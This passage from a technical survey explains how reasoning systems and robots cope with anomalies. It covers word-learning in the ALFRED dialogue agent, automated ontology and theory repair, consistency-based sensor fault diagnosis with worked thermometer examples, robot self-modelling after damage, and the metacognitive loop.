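4. The clerk probably meant "Office(Lee, 14)".
5. Office(Lee, 14).

Only the last line is about Lee. The first four are about pieces of writing, and each is a correct sentence even though the writing it describes is not. Line 2 requires only a search of the vocabulary, like the searches active logic uses to find out what a reasoner doesn't know.

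Some errors have more than one plausible repair. The missing bracket in "Office(Lee, 14" can only go at the end, but someone who types "¬(p ∧ q" may have meant ¬(p ∧ q), which means that p and q are not both true, or ¬(p) ∧ q, which means that p is false and q is true. The robot can keep the string, list both readings, and ask or wait for more evidence. A parser that always adds the missing bracket at the end would choose the first reading without recording the second.

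This approach still relies on some fixed conventions, but at a lower level, where changes are rarer. To put a string in quotation marks, the robot has to recognise its characters, so it couldn't quote text from a file in an unfamiliar character encoding.

### Using a word and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. In an example from Wilson (2011), *A Computational Theory of the Use-Mention Distinction in Natural Language*, a sentence about a cat on a mat uses the word "cat", while a sentence about the number of letters in "cat" mentions it. Anderson, Okamoto and colleagues, in *The Use-Mention Distinction and its Importance to HCI*, argue that a program needs this distinction to hold even a simple conversation about words.

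They adopt the philosopher Paul Saka's account, in which a word can direct attention to its spelling, its sound, its dictionary entry, the concept it expresses, and the things in the world to which that concept applies (its referents). Speakers use a word when they want to direct attention to its referents, and mention it when they want to direct attention to any of the others.

Suppose a program that controls trains knows one called Metroliner, and a user asks for "Metro". Leaving out sound, since the user is typing, the program's knowledge might look like this:

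| | "Metroliner" | "Metro" |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | M-e-t-r-o-l-i-n-e-r | M-e-t-r-o |
| Dictionary entry | A noun, the name of a train | Missing |
| Concept | A particular passenger train | Unknown |
| Referent | The train now at Boston | Unknown |

A program that stores only referents can't represent the second column. If it stores the layers separately, it can record that it has a spelling and nothing else, and later add that two spellings have the same referent.

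The system also has to recognise when somebody is mentioning a word rather than using it. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a train to "Bean Town" and then explains that "Bean Town" means Boston. If the program treats the explanation as another use of the name, it will look for a city called Bean Town and fail again for the same reason. Quotation marks would help, but people don't pronounce them, often don't type them, and also use them for other purposes, such as emphasis. Words like "means" are a useful clue. So is the context, because if the program has just asked for a definition, the answer is likely to mention the word.

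Children learn to do this early. Anderson and colleagues cite, among other evidence, a child of two and a half who was practising alone, saying "berries" and correcting "barries". It has been harder for programs. Wilson collected and labelled examples of mentioned language and found that simple rules could detect some common forms, but did not expect programs to detect the full range in the foreseeable future.

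### From "Bostn" to "Metro"

Spelling correctors commonly use edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one word into another. A program can calculate it by comparing longer and longer beginnings of the two words. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i letters of one word and the first j letters of the other, then

D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, and D(i−1, j−1) + c,

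where c is 0 if letter i of the first word is the same as letter j of the second, and 1 if it isn't. The three options correspond to deleting a letter, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. The distance from an empty string to a word is the number of letters in the word.

A spelling corrector that allows only one edit will change "Bostn" to "Boston", which takes one insertion. It won't change "Metro" to "Metroliner", because that takes five.

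Raising the limit to five doesn't solve the problem, because "Metro" is also five edits from "Boston" (four replacements and an added n). The city would match as well as the right train. The program can rule out Boston if it can determine that the missing word must name a train. It could also have a rule that people often shorten names to their first few letters. Neither helps with "Bean Town", a nickname for Boston that isn't based on its spelling. The nickname has to be in the program's vocabulary already, or someone has to supply it.

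A limit of one edit can also be too high. "Lea" is one edit from "Lee", and "Jim" is one edit from "Kim". If the robot reads Office(Lea, 3), the clerk may have mistyped Lee's name, or somebody called Lea may have joined the company.

### How ALFRED learns a name

The Maryland group's dialogue program ALFRED, which repeats unanswered questions and eventually stops waiting, can also ask about words. *Towards domain-independent, task-oriented, conversational adequacy* (Josyula, Anderson and Perlis, 2003) traces how ALFRED handles the request "Send Metro to Baltimore". The trains it knows are Metroliner, Northstar and Bullet.

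ALFRED first identifies the request as a command for the trains and looks up its form, which is "send", then a train, then a city. It finds no train called Metro, so it records that it needs the word's meaning and suspends work on the request. It searches its knowledge base, finds no meaning, and asks, "What does 'Metro' mean?" It also records that it expects the user to answer.

The user types only "Metroliner". ALFRED expects a definition, so it interprets the reply as "'Metro' means Metroliner", even though the word alone is neither a command nor a sentence. ALFRED now has the definition it needed, so it resumes the suspended request and sends the train. The user doesn't have to repeat the request, and ALFRED will recognise "Metro" next time. According to Anderson and Perlis, the original train program would only have reported that it couldn't process the request.

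*Application of MCL in a dialog agent*, by Josyula, Fults and colleagues, describes a later version of ALFRED that asks a better question. It uses the form of the command to work out that "Metro" must be a train, and asks, "Which train is Metro?" In the paper's example, the user replies "Subway", another name that ALFRED doesn't know. ALFRED records that Metro is Subway, tries the original request again, and still can't find a train, so it asks which train Subway is. When the user says "Metroliner", ALFRED follows the chain from Metro to Subway to Metroliner and carries out the request. It can recover from a failed repair because it checks whether the user's answer solved the original problem.

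These papers contain worked examples but no trials that show how often users got what they wanted. Their descriptions of how ALFRED stores words also conflict, possibly because they cover different versions. Anderson and Perlis credit it with separate representations of spelling, concept and referent, while the later paper lists separating the word "Metroliner" from the idea of the train as future work. Either way, the later example needs only links between alternative names, so it is weak evidence that a program needs all of these representations. They matter more when a user wants to discuss a word's spelling or withdraw something said earlier.

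ALFRED could learn new names for trains it already knew and new ways to give commands it already had, including combinations of those commands. If the user had answered that Metro was a train delivered that morning, the 2003 version would have had no known train to link the name to. Because ALFRED keeps what it learns, if a second user calls a different train "Metro", it will assume they mean Metroliner without asking.

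### When two programs write the same fact differently

Programs that exchange facts have the same problem, often with no person available to explain. A spelling corrector can't help with Office(14, Lee), the entry from the database that puts the room first, because every word in it is spelt correctly.

Ontology matching compares two systems' complete ontologies before they begin to work together and produces a table of correspondences. In *Dynamic, automatic, first-order ontology repair by diagnosis of failed plan execution*, McNeill and Bundy doubted that this would suit agents that meet briefly on a network. Such agents may not know in advance whom they will deal with, may use only a small part of their ontologies, and may keep the rest confidential. Their Ontology Repair System (ORS) makes repairs only after a plan fails, and changes only what seems to have caused the failure.

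In one example, an agent acting for a researcher plans to submit a conference paper, register and book a room. Before accepting the paper, the publication agent asks whether it is a PDF, which the researcher's agent didn't expect. The researcher's agent answers that the paper is in another format, and the publication agent refuses it. ORS infers that a paper must be a PDF to be submitted, adds that condition to its rule, and makes a new plan that converts the file first.

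That repair changes a rule but uses the existing vocabulary. Registration requires a change to the vocabulary itself. The agent has the fact Money(PA, 100), which states that it (PA stands for planning agent) has 100 to spend, and it expects the registration agent to ask about a sentence of that form. The question that arrives is Money(PA, Credit-Card, ?Amount), with a question mark to show what the registration agent wants to know. When registration then fails, ORS makes the repair in these steps:

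1. It compares the unexpected question with the one it expected. The predicate (the name before the bracket) is the same, but there is an additional argument.
2. It finds out what kind of thing Credit-Card is, if necessary by asking. It is a method of payment.
3. It changes the definition of Money from two arguments to three: an agent, a payment method and an amount.
4. It rewrites every stored sentence that contains Money. The fact behind the failed step becomes Money(PA, Credit-Card, 100).
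5. It checks that it can pay by credit card, and makes a new plan.

At step 4, ORS lacks some of the information it needs. Suppose the agent also had a note that a colleague had 40 to spend, Money(Lee, 40). ORS can work out where the new argument goes and what type it should be, but it can't learn from the conversation how Lee will pay. It therefore writes a placeholder, as in Money(Lee, ?, 40), and the agent can't use that sentence in a plan until somebody fills it in. Even a correct repair can make many other facts temporarily unusable in this way.

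Belief revision alone could not have made this change, because it chooses among sentences that the agent can already write. McNeill and Bundy compare this to buying something from a slot machine. A buyer knows that an item costs £5 and brings a £5 note, but finds that the machine takes only coins, and then that it rejects a new kind of 50p coin. To describe how the machine works, the buyer needs categories such as "coins other than the new 50p", which were not part of the original belief about the price.

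ORS makes the generous assumptions that the other agents are honest and helpful, share a message format, and are always right in a disagreement about notation. It can fail when two errors interact. It also has trouble recognising a familiar condition under an unfamiliar name. For example, if the registration agent asks about a Submitted-Item and ORS has no record that a paper is a kind of item, it will treat the question as an additional condition. The agent trying to register will then sometimes wrongly conclude that it can't.

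### How many mismatches could ORS repair?

In the first of two evaluation stages, McNeill and Bundy ran ORS on seven ontologies, three adapted from existing ones and four based on planning scenarios for which they invented the mismatches. ORS repaired every kind of mismatch they had designed it to handle.

In the second stage they compared different versions of large, real ontologies and classified the changes. They didn't run ORS on each change, which would have meant constructing a plan that failed because of it. They judged whether ORS could have made the repair if such a plan had failed. The result depends heavily on which changes count. The numbers per thousand in this table follow from their percentages:

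| Changes counted | Number per 1,000 | Repairable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 388 | 38.8% |
| Without comments, formatting and unclear cases | 862 | 388 | 45.0% |
| Also without changes that ORS's restricted language can't express or that can't make a plan fail | 548 | 388 | 70.8% |

The 70.8 per cent figure fairly measures how well the method covers the problems it addresses. The 45 per cent figure is a better guide to how often two real systems could resolve their differences this way, because a program has no use for a repaired comment but may well encounter a complicated class definition. Small changes to ORS would have let it handle a further 6.5 per cent of all mismatches. Nearly 9 per cent were compound or arbitrary changes, which its one-at-a-time method could not handle.

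These ontologies were also not designed for planning, and the people who changed them expected other people to read the results. The proportions could be quite different for two databases that exchange thousands of messages a day.

### Changing the language to block a conclusion

An unwanted conclusion can also reveal that a notation is too coarse. Bundy (2013), in *The Interaction of Representation and Reasoning*, presents an example from an ontology called KnowItAll, which listed both Tokyo and Kyoto as capitals of Japan. With the rule that a country has only one capital,

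cap_of(x, z) ∧ cap_of(y, z) → x = y,

a program can prove that Tokyo and Kyoto are the same city. Belief revision would remove one of the two facts or the rule. An algorithm called Reformation looks at how the proof matches expressions with each other, and changes the language so that a match the proof depends on no longer works. One such change would be to add an argument for the period. The facts become cap_of(Tokyo, Japan, present) and cap_of(Kyoto, Japan, past), and the rule applies only to two capitals in the same period. Both facts survive, and the false conclusion no longer follows.

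Bundy and his colleagues at Edinburgh later built the ABC system, which combines Reformation with belief revision and abduction (adding assumptions that would explain an observation). In *An overview of the ABC Repair System for Datalog-like Theories*, Li and Bundy show how it repairs a small theory about birds. Datalog is a restricted logic in which a program can always determine whether a conclusion follows. The user supplies the theory, a list of conclusions it should support and a list of those it shouldn't. In this example, the theory should support the conclusions that Polly flies and that Polly and Tweety both have feathers, but not that Tweety, a penguin, flies.

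| Before | After |
|---|---|
| penguin(X) → bird(X) | penguin(X) → bird(X, special) |
| bird(X) → feathered(X) | bird(X, Y) → feathered(X) |
| bird(X) → fly(X) | bird(X, normal) → fly(X) |
| bird(polly) | bird(polly, normal) |
| penguin(tweety) | penguin(tweety) |

In the original theory, Tweety is a penguin, therefore a bird, and therefore flies. After the repair, "bird" has a second argument for the type of bird. The rule about feathers accepts any type, so Tweety still has feathers. The rule about flying accepts only the normal type, so it no longer applies to Tweety. The program can establish that the theory needs this distinction, but it itself calls the two types dummy1 and dummy2, so a person has to recognise what the distinction is.

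The published overview lists applications, including the diagnosis of faults in computer networks, but gives no success rates. Urbonas, Bundy and colleagues report in *The Use of Max-Sat for Optimal Choice of Automated Theory Repairs* that the system suggests too many repairs, and they describe a way to discard any repair that another one beats. Several may remain, and in the network application an expert chooses among them.

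The choice of examples matters even more than the choice of repair. In another application, researchers gave the system correct rules of arithmetic together with a pupil's wrong answers, and it changed the rules until they produced those answers. This is a clever way to find out what the pupil misunderstands. But because the method fits the rules to whatever examples it is given, using the robot's wrongly corrected records as examples would change the robot's rules to agree with those errors.

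### When the categories themselves don't fit

In all these repairs, somebody already has the right category. The registration agent knows about payment methods, and the user knows which train is Metro. Anderson and Perlis describe a case where nobody has the right category. In their thought experiment, a robot called MarSciE classified more than 90 per cent of rock samples correctly at a desert test site on Earth, but on Mars it classifies nearly everything as "unknown".

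MarSciE is working exactly as designed, but it detects a problem by comparing its performance with its expectations. It first tests itself on rocks of known types and classifies them all correctly, so its instruments and classification routines are probably sound. The problem may be that its categories don't suit the rocks. Because Earth is 22 light-minutes away, MarSciE looks for patterns in the unknown samples before requesting advice, and finds four groups.

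The scientists on Earth recognise one group as a new, granite-like rock. The other three are known rocks that nobody expected in that area, and two of them are the same kind of schist. The scientists tell MarSciE to merge those two, retrain on the resulting three categories, and keep checking whether the new rock should remain a separate category.

In 2005 Anderson and Perlis acknowledged that such a robot was beyond the state of the art, though they thought most of the parts existed. Their story mainly illustrates how much each party contributes. MarSciE can find groups in its measurements, but it can't tell that the difference between the two schists is geologically unimportant. More sorting wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because it depends on what geologists want categories for.

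In the story, MarSciE also has the considerable advantage of being able to answer "unknown". If its designers had made it always choose the nearest existing category, it would have sent back a full set of plausible labels, with the new rock listed as ordinary granite, and nothing would have prompted MarSciE or the scientists to look again.

### Misreadings that nobody notices

A system that tolerates more irregularities in its input gives fewer warnings, and some of the missing warnings would have been useful. Suppose the earlier entry Office(Lea, 3) is correct and Lea is a newcomer. A robot that automatically corrects "Lea" to "Lee" now has two offices for Lee. If it follows the common rule that newer entries override older ones, it concludes that Lee has moved to room 3 and starts delivering Lee's parcels to Lea. The belief revision works properly, but the spelling correction made the entry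 false.

The correction may still have been a reasonable guess. Suppose the clerk makes ten entries a month about Lee and mistypes the name as "Lea" in one entry out of 200, or once every twenty months. If somebody called Lea joins the company once in ten years, such errors are six times as common as newcomers called Lea, so the robot should at first treat "Lea" as more likely to be a typing error.

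If the next entry also reads "Lea", a newcomer becomes the more likely explanation. A second typing error has a probability of only 1 in 200, but if there is a newcomer, and half of the entries are now about that person, the probability of a second "Lea" is 1 in 2. The odds shift from 6 to 1 in favour of an error to about 17 to 1 in favour of a newcomer. The robot can make this calculation only if it has kept the original spelling. A corrector that replaces "Lea" with "Lee" and discards what the clerk typed will make the same guess every time. The train program kept the user's literal words beside its interpretation, so it could go back to them when the user objected, and the same precaution is worth taking here.

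ORS also misses some mismatches because it investigates only when a plan fails. If a needless condition makes an agent convert every paper to PDF for a publisher that accepts any format, the conversions succeed and the agent never learns that they were unnecessary.

Large language models make silent misreading easier. They divide text into short pieces from a fixed list, which normally includes the individual characters or bytes, so no string falls outside it. "Bostn" produces a different sequence of pieces from "Boston", but the model can process both. It therefore has no built-in signal that a word is unknown, whereas ALFRED gets one when it looks up "Metro" and finds nothing. This is often an advantage, because a model that has learned Boston's nickname from its training data can interpret "Bean Town" correctly without asking. But it may also guess that "Metro" means Metroliner when the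 railway has just bought a train called Metro.

A designer can restore part of the lookup by having ordinary software check that the train named in a command is on the current list before the command reaches the railway. This check will stop a request for a train that doesn't exist, but not a request for a real train the user didn't mean. To catch that mistake, the program can state its interpretation ("Sending Metroliner to Baltimore") and give the user time to object.

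Some changes to databases and software tools also cause visible errors, while others cause errors that nobody notices. If an administrator renames the column "office" to "room", a program's query for "office" will normally produce an error message, and the program can then read the new column names and try again. If the administrator keeps the name "office" but starts using the column for the branch where somebody works, the query succeeds. The robot might receive the number 14 and drive to room 14 when it should have gone to another building. A type check catches the swapped arguments in Office(14, Lee), because 14 is not a person, but it misses the swap when a tool that used to take the starting room first now takes the destination first, because both are rooms.

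The robot can guard against some of these changes by testing known cases, as MarSciE did with its rocks. Each morning it could look up three offices it visited the day before and compare the answers with what it found there. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving overnight, and people move independently, the chance that all three have moved is one in a billion, so three wrong answers would point to a change in the database. But a whole department may change floors at once, so the robot should choose its three offices from different departments.

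## How can a system carry on when its sensors or effectors change?

A sensor reading can be wrong even when its format is correct. A reading of "150 centimetres" from the delivery robot's range finder looks the same whether or not there is anything at that distance. The robot's effectors, the parts through which it acts, can also start responding differently to the same commands.

### How a part can change

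Four kinds of change call for different responses:

| Change | Range finder | Wheel | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Readings grow by a centimetre a week | The tread wears down | Estimate the error and correct for it |
| Breakage | It always reads zero | Its motor stops | Ignore the part and use another |
| Replacement by a different part | The new one reports inches | The new one is larger | Learn the new relation between signal and result |
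| Unsuitable conditions | Its beam passes through a glass door | It slips on a wet floor | Rely on something else until conditions change |

The signal alone doesn't always show which of these has happened. In *A knowledge-based system approach for sensor fault modeling, detection and mitigation*, Da Silva, Saxena and colleagues (2012) classify sensor faults by how they change the signal. Bias adds a constant, drift adds a growing amount, scaling multiplies the signal, and dropout removes it. A new range finder that reports inches would look like a scaling fault with a factor of about 0.39, although it works correctly. The glass door would produce none of these patterns, because the range finder correctly measures the distance to whatever is behind the glass.

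Da Silva and colleagues also describe the probable cause of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. As the craft descended, its landing legs unfolded with a jolt, which triggered a small switch meant to detect contact with the ground. The switch had responded to a real movement, but the software treated its signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

### The world, the sensor or the belief

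Suppose the robot's map shows ten metres of clear corridor, but its range finder reports an obstacle at one and a half metres. The same reading could have three explanations. Somebody may have left a trolley there, in which case the robot should go round it. The range finder may be faulty, in which case the robot should stop relying on it. Or the robot may have left the lift on the wrong floor, in which case it needs to work out where it is.

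Di Giusto and Governatori show that how an agent should handle conflicting information depends on what its designer assumes about the sensors and the world. If the sensors are reliable and the world never changes, a clash between readings and rules means that the rules are wrong. If the sensors are reliable but the world changes, anything except the latest reading may be out of date. If the sensors are unreliable, the agent has to weigh their reports by its confidence in each, and it may reject the newest one. A robot in an ordinary building usually has unreliable sensors, and its world changes as well.

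A system may also have no figures for how reliable its sensors are. Angiulli, Greco and Palopoli (2010), in *Detecting and Repairing Anomalous Evolutions in Noisy Environments*, study this case with the example of an agent that parks cars in two buildings joined by a lift. One sensor reports free spaces on level 2, and another reports that the spaces on that level are in the left-hand building. The agent goes there, and a third sensor reports no free spaces. The third sensor may be wrong, or the second may be wrong and the spaces may be in the right-hand building, in which case the agent should expect the third reading.

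Angiulli and colleagues define a repair as an alternative set of readings that agrees with the agent's background knowledge. They trust that knowledge, so their method looks for the fault only among the readings. But if another driver took the last space while the agent was in the lift, all three sensors were right and the agent was wrong to assume that nothing had changed.

### Three thermometers in one room

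A more general method, consistency-based diagnosis, comes from 1987 papers by Raymond Reiter and by Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams. It needs a list of components, a description of how they behave when they work, and some observations. It doesn't need a description of how they fail, which is useful because things can break in ways nobody has listed.

A conflict set is a set of components that, given the observations, can't all be working. A diagnosis is a set of components such that the observations are consistent with those components being faulty and all the others working. A diagnosis is minimal if removing any component from it leaves a set that isn't a diagnosis.

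Take three thermometers in one room that read 20, 21 and 35 degrees. Working thermometers agree to within 2 degrees, so for any two of them, i and j, with readings tᵢ and tⱼ,

Works(i) ∧ Works(j) → |tᵢ − tⱼ| ≤ 2.

Thermometers 1 and 3 differ by 15 degrees, which makes {1, 3} a conflict set. Thermometers 2 and 3 differ by 14, so {2, 3} is another. Thermometers 1 and 2 differ by only one degree and don't conflict. Reiter proved that the minimal diagnoses are the smallest sets that include at least one member of every conflict set, in the sense that no member is superfluous. Here a program can simply check the candidates:

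| Supposed faulty | Supposed working | Consistent with the readings? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | No, 3 disagrees with both others |
| 1 | 2, 3 | No, they differ by 14 degrees |
| 2 | 1, 3 | No, they differ by 15 degrees |
| 3 | 1, 2 | Yes, they differ by 1 degree |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | Yes, 3 has nothing to disagree with |

Every other candidate includes thermometer 3 and at least one unnecessary suspect, so the minimal diagnoses are {3} and {1, 2}. The rule can't be used to choose between them.

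Failure rates can help a system choose between diagnoses. If each thermometer fails independently with a probability of 1 in 100, {3} is 99 times as likely as {1, 2}. But if thermometers 1 and 2 share a cable, and there is a 1 in 200 chance of a cable fault that lowers both readings together, the odds in favour of {3} drop to about 2 to 1, so majority voting works only if the sensors don't share a cause of failure.

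A fourth thermometer with its own cable might show which thermometers are faulty. If it read 20, the minimal diagnoses would be {3} and {1, 2, 4}, and one fault is much more likely than three. If it read 34, they would be {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which is no help. A test at a known temperature is better. Thermometer 3 should read 0 in melting ice, and a reading of 15 would show that it is 15 degrees too high.

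Somebody could also test thermometer 3 by hanging it beside thermometer 1. If it then read 20, it would be sound, and its old place was probably above a radiator. The diagnosis missed this explanation because the rule depends on the assumption that all three thermometers are measuring the same temperature. A designer can add that assumption, R, to the list of things that could be wrong. The conflict sets then become {1, 3, R} and {2, 3, R}, and the minimal diagnoses are {R}, {3} and {1, 2}. The same calculation now covers a false assumption as well as a faulty sensor, but only for assumptions the designer has listed.

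Fifty sensors give about 10¹⁵ possible sets of faulty sensors, but only 1,275 contain just one or two, so it makes sense to check those first. De Kleer and Williams also used probabilities to choose the next measurement that was likely to leave the least uncertainty.

The measurement needed to confirm a fault may not be available. According to da Silva and colleagues, the Mars rover Opportunity used an unexpected amount of current at night after it landed in January 2004, and engineers suspected that a heater in its instrument arm had stuck on. Only two of the arm's five actuators had temperature sensors. The actuator with the suspected heater was one of them, but its sensor had failed in tests before launch, and the project had judged it too risky to replace.

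TU Graz's project *Belief Repair for Intelligent Autonomous Robots* (2010–2014) aimed to apply diagnosis to a robot's beliefs, such as a mistaken belief about which office it is in. The plan was for the robot to use background knowledge of how it and its surroundings should work to find beliefs that might be wrong, then generate actions to collect the missing evidence and confirm or delete those beliefs.

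The delivery robot might believe that it is on the first floor and then read "214" on a door. It could suspect either its belief about the lift or its reading of the sign, and drive back to the lift to check the floor number. Belief revision would instead have it choose between the two without going back to check. The project's description gives these aims but no results, so it is evidence only that the researchers had a sensible design.

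### A sensor-fault system and its results

Da Silva and colleagues tested their system, which monitors an electric motor that moves a rod by turning a screw. Three accelerometers measure vibration in different directions, and two thermocouples measure temperature. The system's rules compare the five signals. If the ball bearings in the screw jam, all five change at about the same time. If a metal surface starts to flake, only the vibration signals change. If only one signal changes, the system treats this as a likely sensor fault.

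The researchers used recordings from a test stand, some of them with real mechanical faults, and added simulated sensor faults. The system identified a constant error in a temperature signal once the error reached 10 per cent under a high load or 20 per cent under a low one. In 22 tests of drift, it missed some slow drifts and mistook others for constant errors, but it raised no false alarms. It recognised the jam and the flaking in all 12 tests of those faults.

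An earlier neural network had performed about as well on the faults it covered, but it handled only four combinations of sensor and fault, while the rules handled 14. To add a combination, engineers would have had to collect more data and retrain the network. With the rules, they could reuse one description of a thermocouple for every thermocouple. However, the rules needed more tuning by hand and drew on what the group had learned from building the network.

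In the most relevant test for perturbation tolerance, one thermocouple failed at 10 seconds and the screw jammed at 20. The other four signals changed between 20.5 and 22.5 seconds. The system ignored the failed thermocouple and diagnosed the jam from these four signals, which were enough to distinguish a jam from flaking.

The system can also correct a faulty signal. When a thermocouple developed a constant error at 10 seconds, the system estimated the error, began subtracting it at 12.5 seconds, and reduced the remaining error to about 0.4 °F. Such a correction could be dangerous if the motor really was getting hotter, because it would hide the overheating. Comparing the signal with other sensors gives some protection if they also respond to the heat.

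Redundancy gives less protection when conditions affect many sensors at once. Temperature sensors failed on all four Pioneer Venus probes as they descended through the lowest 12.5 kilometres of the atmosphere, and a spare sensor of the same design would probably have failed too. Da Silva and colleagues include the probes in their list of past failures, although they consider a simultaneous failure of all the sensors extremely unlikely.

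### When the sensors are sound but the conditions are wrong

In 2005, Anderson and Perlis described an imaginary search-and-rescue vehicle whose sensors fail in different conditions. It looks for survivors in a damaged building with a camera, a heat detector and a microphone. In thick dust, it can find people by their heat when the camera shows nothing. In a fire, the heat detector may be less useful than the camera, and listening for voices may work better than either.

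The vehicle should infer less from its camera while it is in the dust, rather than mark the camera as faulty, since the camera will work again once the vehicle leaves. Suppose there is an even chance that somebody is in a room. In clear air the camera detects nine people out of ten, and it reports a person in one empty room out of twenty. If it detects nobody, the chance that somebody is there falls to about 10 per cent. If dust reduces its detection rate to one in ten, the same result leaves the chance at 49 per cent, and the vehicle should search the room by other means.

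To make this adjustment, the vehicle has to recognise that the camera is working badly. A working detector may find nobody because the room is empty, so Anderson and Perlis combine two clues: one detector is finding people while another isn't, and some detectors are departing from their normal behaviour. A designer could also add a fixed target, such as a painted mark on the vehicle's own bumper, because a camera that can't find the mark is unlikely to find a survivor.

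They also wanted the vehicle to record the conditions in which each method had worked, so that it could quickly return to that method when those conditions recurred. If no existing method worked, it could retrain a detector. The same monitoring would apply to driving, because this vehicle, like the driverless vehicle at the fence, might make no progress while its sonar showed a clear path. They proposed all of this as a near-term project and had not built the vehicle.

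### Learning the shape of a changed body

A robot can diagnose an effector by comparing the predicted result of a command with the actual result. To make the prediction, it needs a self-model, which is a description of its own body.

Suppose the delivery robot's wheels are 60 centimetres apart and each moves it 50 centimetres per turn. The robot drives each wheel through ten turns, which should take it five metres straight ahead, but its gyroscope shows that it has turned 19 degrees, or a third of a radian, to the left. The angle in radians equals the difference between the distances the wheels covered, divided by the distance between the wheels, so the right wheel must have travelled 20 centimetres further than the left. If the right wheel is unchanged, the left one has worn down and now covers 48 centimetres per turn.

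But a technician might have fitted a larger right wheel that covers 52 centimetres per turn. The robot would change direction by the same amount, so it needs another measurement to tell which wheel changed. With a worn left wheel, the middle of the robot travels 4.9 metres, and with a larger right wheel, 5.1. If the robot measures 4.9, it revises its model and uses the new figure for the left wheel when it plans. To go five metres straight ahead, it then commands ten turns of the right wheel and about 10.4 of the left.

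Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson (2006), in *Resilient machines through continuous self-modeling*, showed that a robot could do this for its whole body. Their four-legged machine worked in a cycle:

1. It made a movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. A program built several candidate models of the body that could explain the recordings.
3. The program looked for a movement about which the candidates made different predictions, and the robot tried it.
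4. After several rounds, the program used the best model to work out a way of walking.

When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its models and found a different gait. The third step serves the same purpose as measuring the distance in the wheel example, because a movement can show which model is right only if the models predict different results for it.

### Where robots that model themselves stand

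Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots*, used a single cheap motion sensor on the body of a six-legged robot. If the body's tilt varies by more than 5 degrees within half a second, and this continues for two seconds, the program flags possible damage. It then represents the body as 18 digits, one per leg segment, with 1 for present and 0 for missing. A lower segment can't be present without the one above it, which leaves 4⁶ = 4,096 possible bodies.

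The program starts with ten candidates and simulates five seconds of walking for each. It compares the simulated motion with the recording, keeps the best five, and replaces the others with altered mixtures of good candidates. It does this for up to 20 rounds.

The program correctly identified the damaged legs in 16 of 18 tests, taking about nine and a half minutes per test. Oddly, all 14 tests with two damaged legs succeeded, but only two of the four with one damaged leg did. In the two failures, the program also marked as damaged a healthy leg that steps in the same group of three as the damaged one. A robot that planned with this model would stop using a working leg. Even in successful tests, the program often got the number of missing segments wrong.

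The program also identified the correct two legs on a sandy, rocky slope. The researchers had locked the damaged segments in place instead of removing them, and they left walking with the revised model to future work.

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; journal version February 2025), a robot arm learns about its body from a camera. The camera records the arm moving through many positions, and a neural network learns to predict which points in space the arm occupies for any set of joint angles. The model learned from 10,000 images was good enough for the arm to follow a spiral and plan a path around obstacles.

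To simulate damage, the researchers replaced a link with a bent one. The camera images no longer matched the model's predictions, which revealed the change, and further training on images of the bent arm made the predictions match again. The researchers measured recovery by prediction accuracy, a weaker test than having the bent arm repeat the spiral. The method also used clean images against a white background. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) tested it with noise and clutter, and added steps to clean up the images and separate the robot from its surroundings.

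A robot can also recover without working out what has happened to its body. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully and colleagues had a damaged six-legged robot try gaits from a large collection prepared in simulation. In less than two minutes it found one that worked, much faster than spending nine and a half minutes identifying the legs. But *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) points out that such methods often depend on the damaged robot still resembling the simulated one, whereas self-modelling can cope with very large changes. A robot can also use a revised self-model for tasks other than walking, such as working out which shelves it can still reach with a bent arm.

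The newest work focuses more on what else has to change when a robot's model of its body changes. In *Know Your Body* (2026), a robot keeps its knowledge of its body separate from its knowledge of the current situation and from its record of past actions and results. When it corrects its estimate of its body, it revises its account of the conditions under which it acted earlier, but not the results it observed. If the delivery robot measured a corridor by counting wheel turns and later finds that the wheel was already worn, the count is still correct, but the robot has to recalculate the length. Doyle's system similarly recorded which conclusions depended on which assumptions.

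Other researchers have extended self-models to humanoid robots. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) describes a robot that identifies its own body on camera by checking which body moves when it moves. It then learns a model of its body's shape and uses the model to reach for targets and plan around obstacles. Because the model covers only shape, not weight or forces, the robot had to be held up while it copied a person's movements.

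A self-modelling system can also mistake a change in the world for a change in its own body. If the delivery robot's left wheel slips on a wet floor, the robot will turn left, just as it does when that wheel is worn. If it then revises its model to account for the turn, it will steer to the right when it reaches dry carpet. It should keep the old model until it has repeated the test on a different floor.

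## Can one general monitoring procedure cover all these changes?

The delivery robot now needs a contradiction rule for its beliefs, a spelling corrector for its input and a driving test for its wheels, and a new kind of problem might require another tool. The Maryland group proposed a single procedure for all of these problems, called the metacognitive loop. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. A system that runs the loop notes an anomaly, assesses it, and guides a response to it.

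### The loop as an algorithm

Perlis (2010), in *BICA and Beyond*, adds that the system must have expectations before it can note anything, and must revise them as it learns. For a robot taking a parcel to the lift, the whole procedure might run as follows:

1. Generate expectations for the current activity. The robot expects to reach the lift within a minute.
2. Compare them with events. After a minute the robot is still in the corridor, so it notes a violation.
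3. Match the violation to one or more types of failure. A wheel may have failed, or the map may be out of date.
4. Choose a response. The robot decides to test its wheels.
5. Apply the response, and form an expectation about the result. The test should move the robot half a metre.
6. Watch what happens. If the trouble stops, the robot keeps any change it has made. If not, it treats the failure as new evidence and returns to step 3.

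Because a repair has expectations of its own, the loop can detect a failed repair in the same way as any other anomaly.

Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, in *The Metacognitive Loop*, list the general responses that they think apply to almost any anomaly. Each can help the delivery robot in one situation and fail it in another:

| Response | Helps when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Try again | The lift was full | The lift is out of service |
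| Ignore it | One range reading is odd and the next is normal | The readings are drifting |
| Confirm the data | The robot misread a door sign | Dirt on the lens spoils every reading |
| Check the equipment | A wheel has worn down | The floor is wet |
| Make small random movements | A wheel has caught on a cable | The robot is at the top of the stairs |
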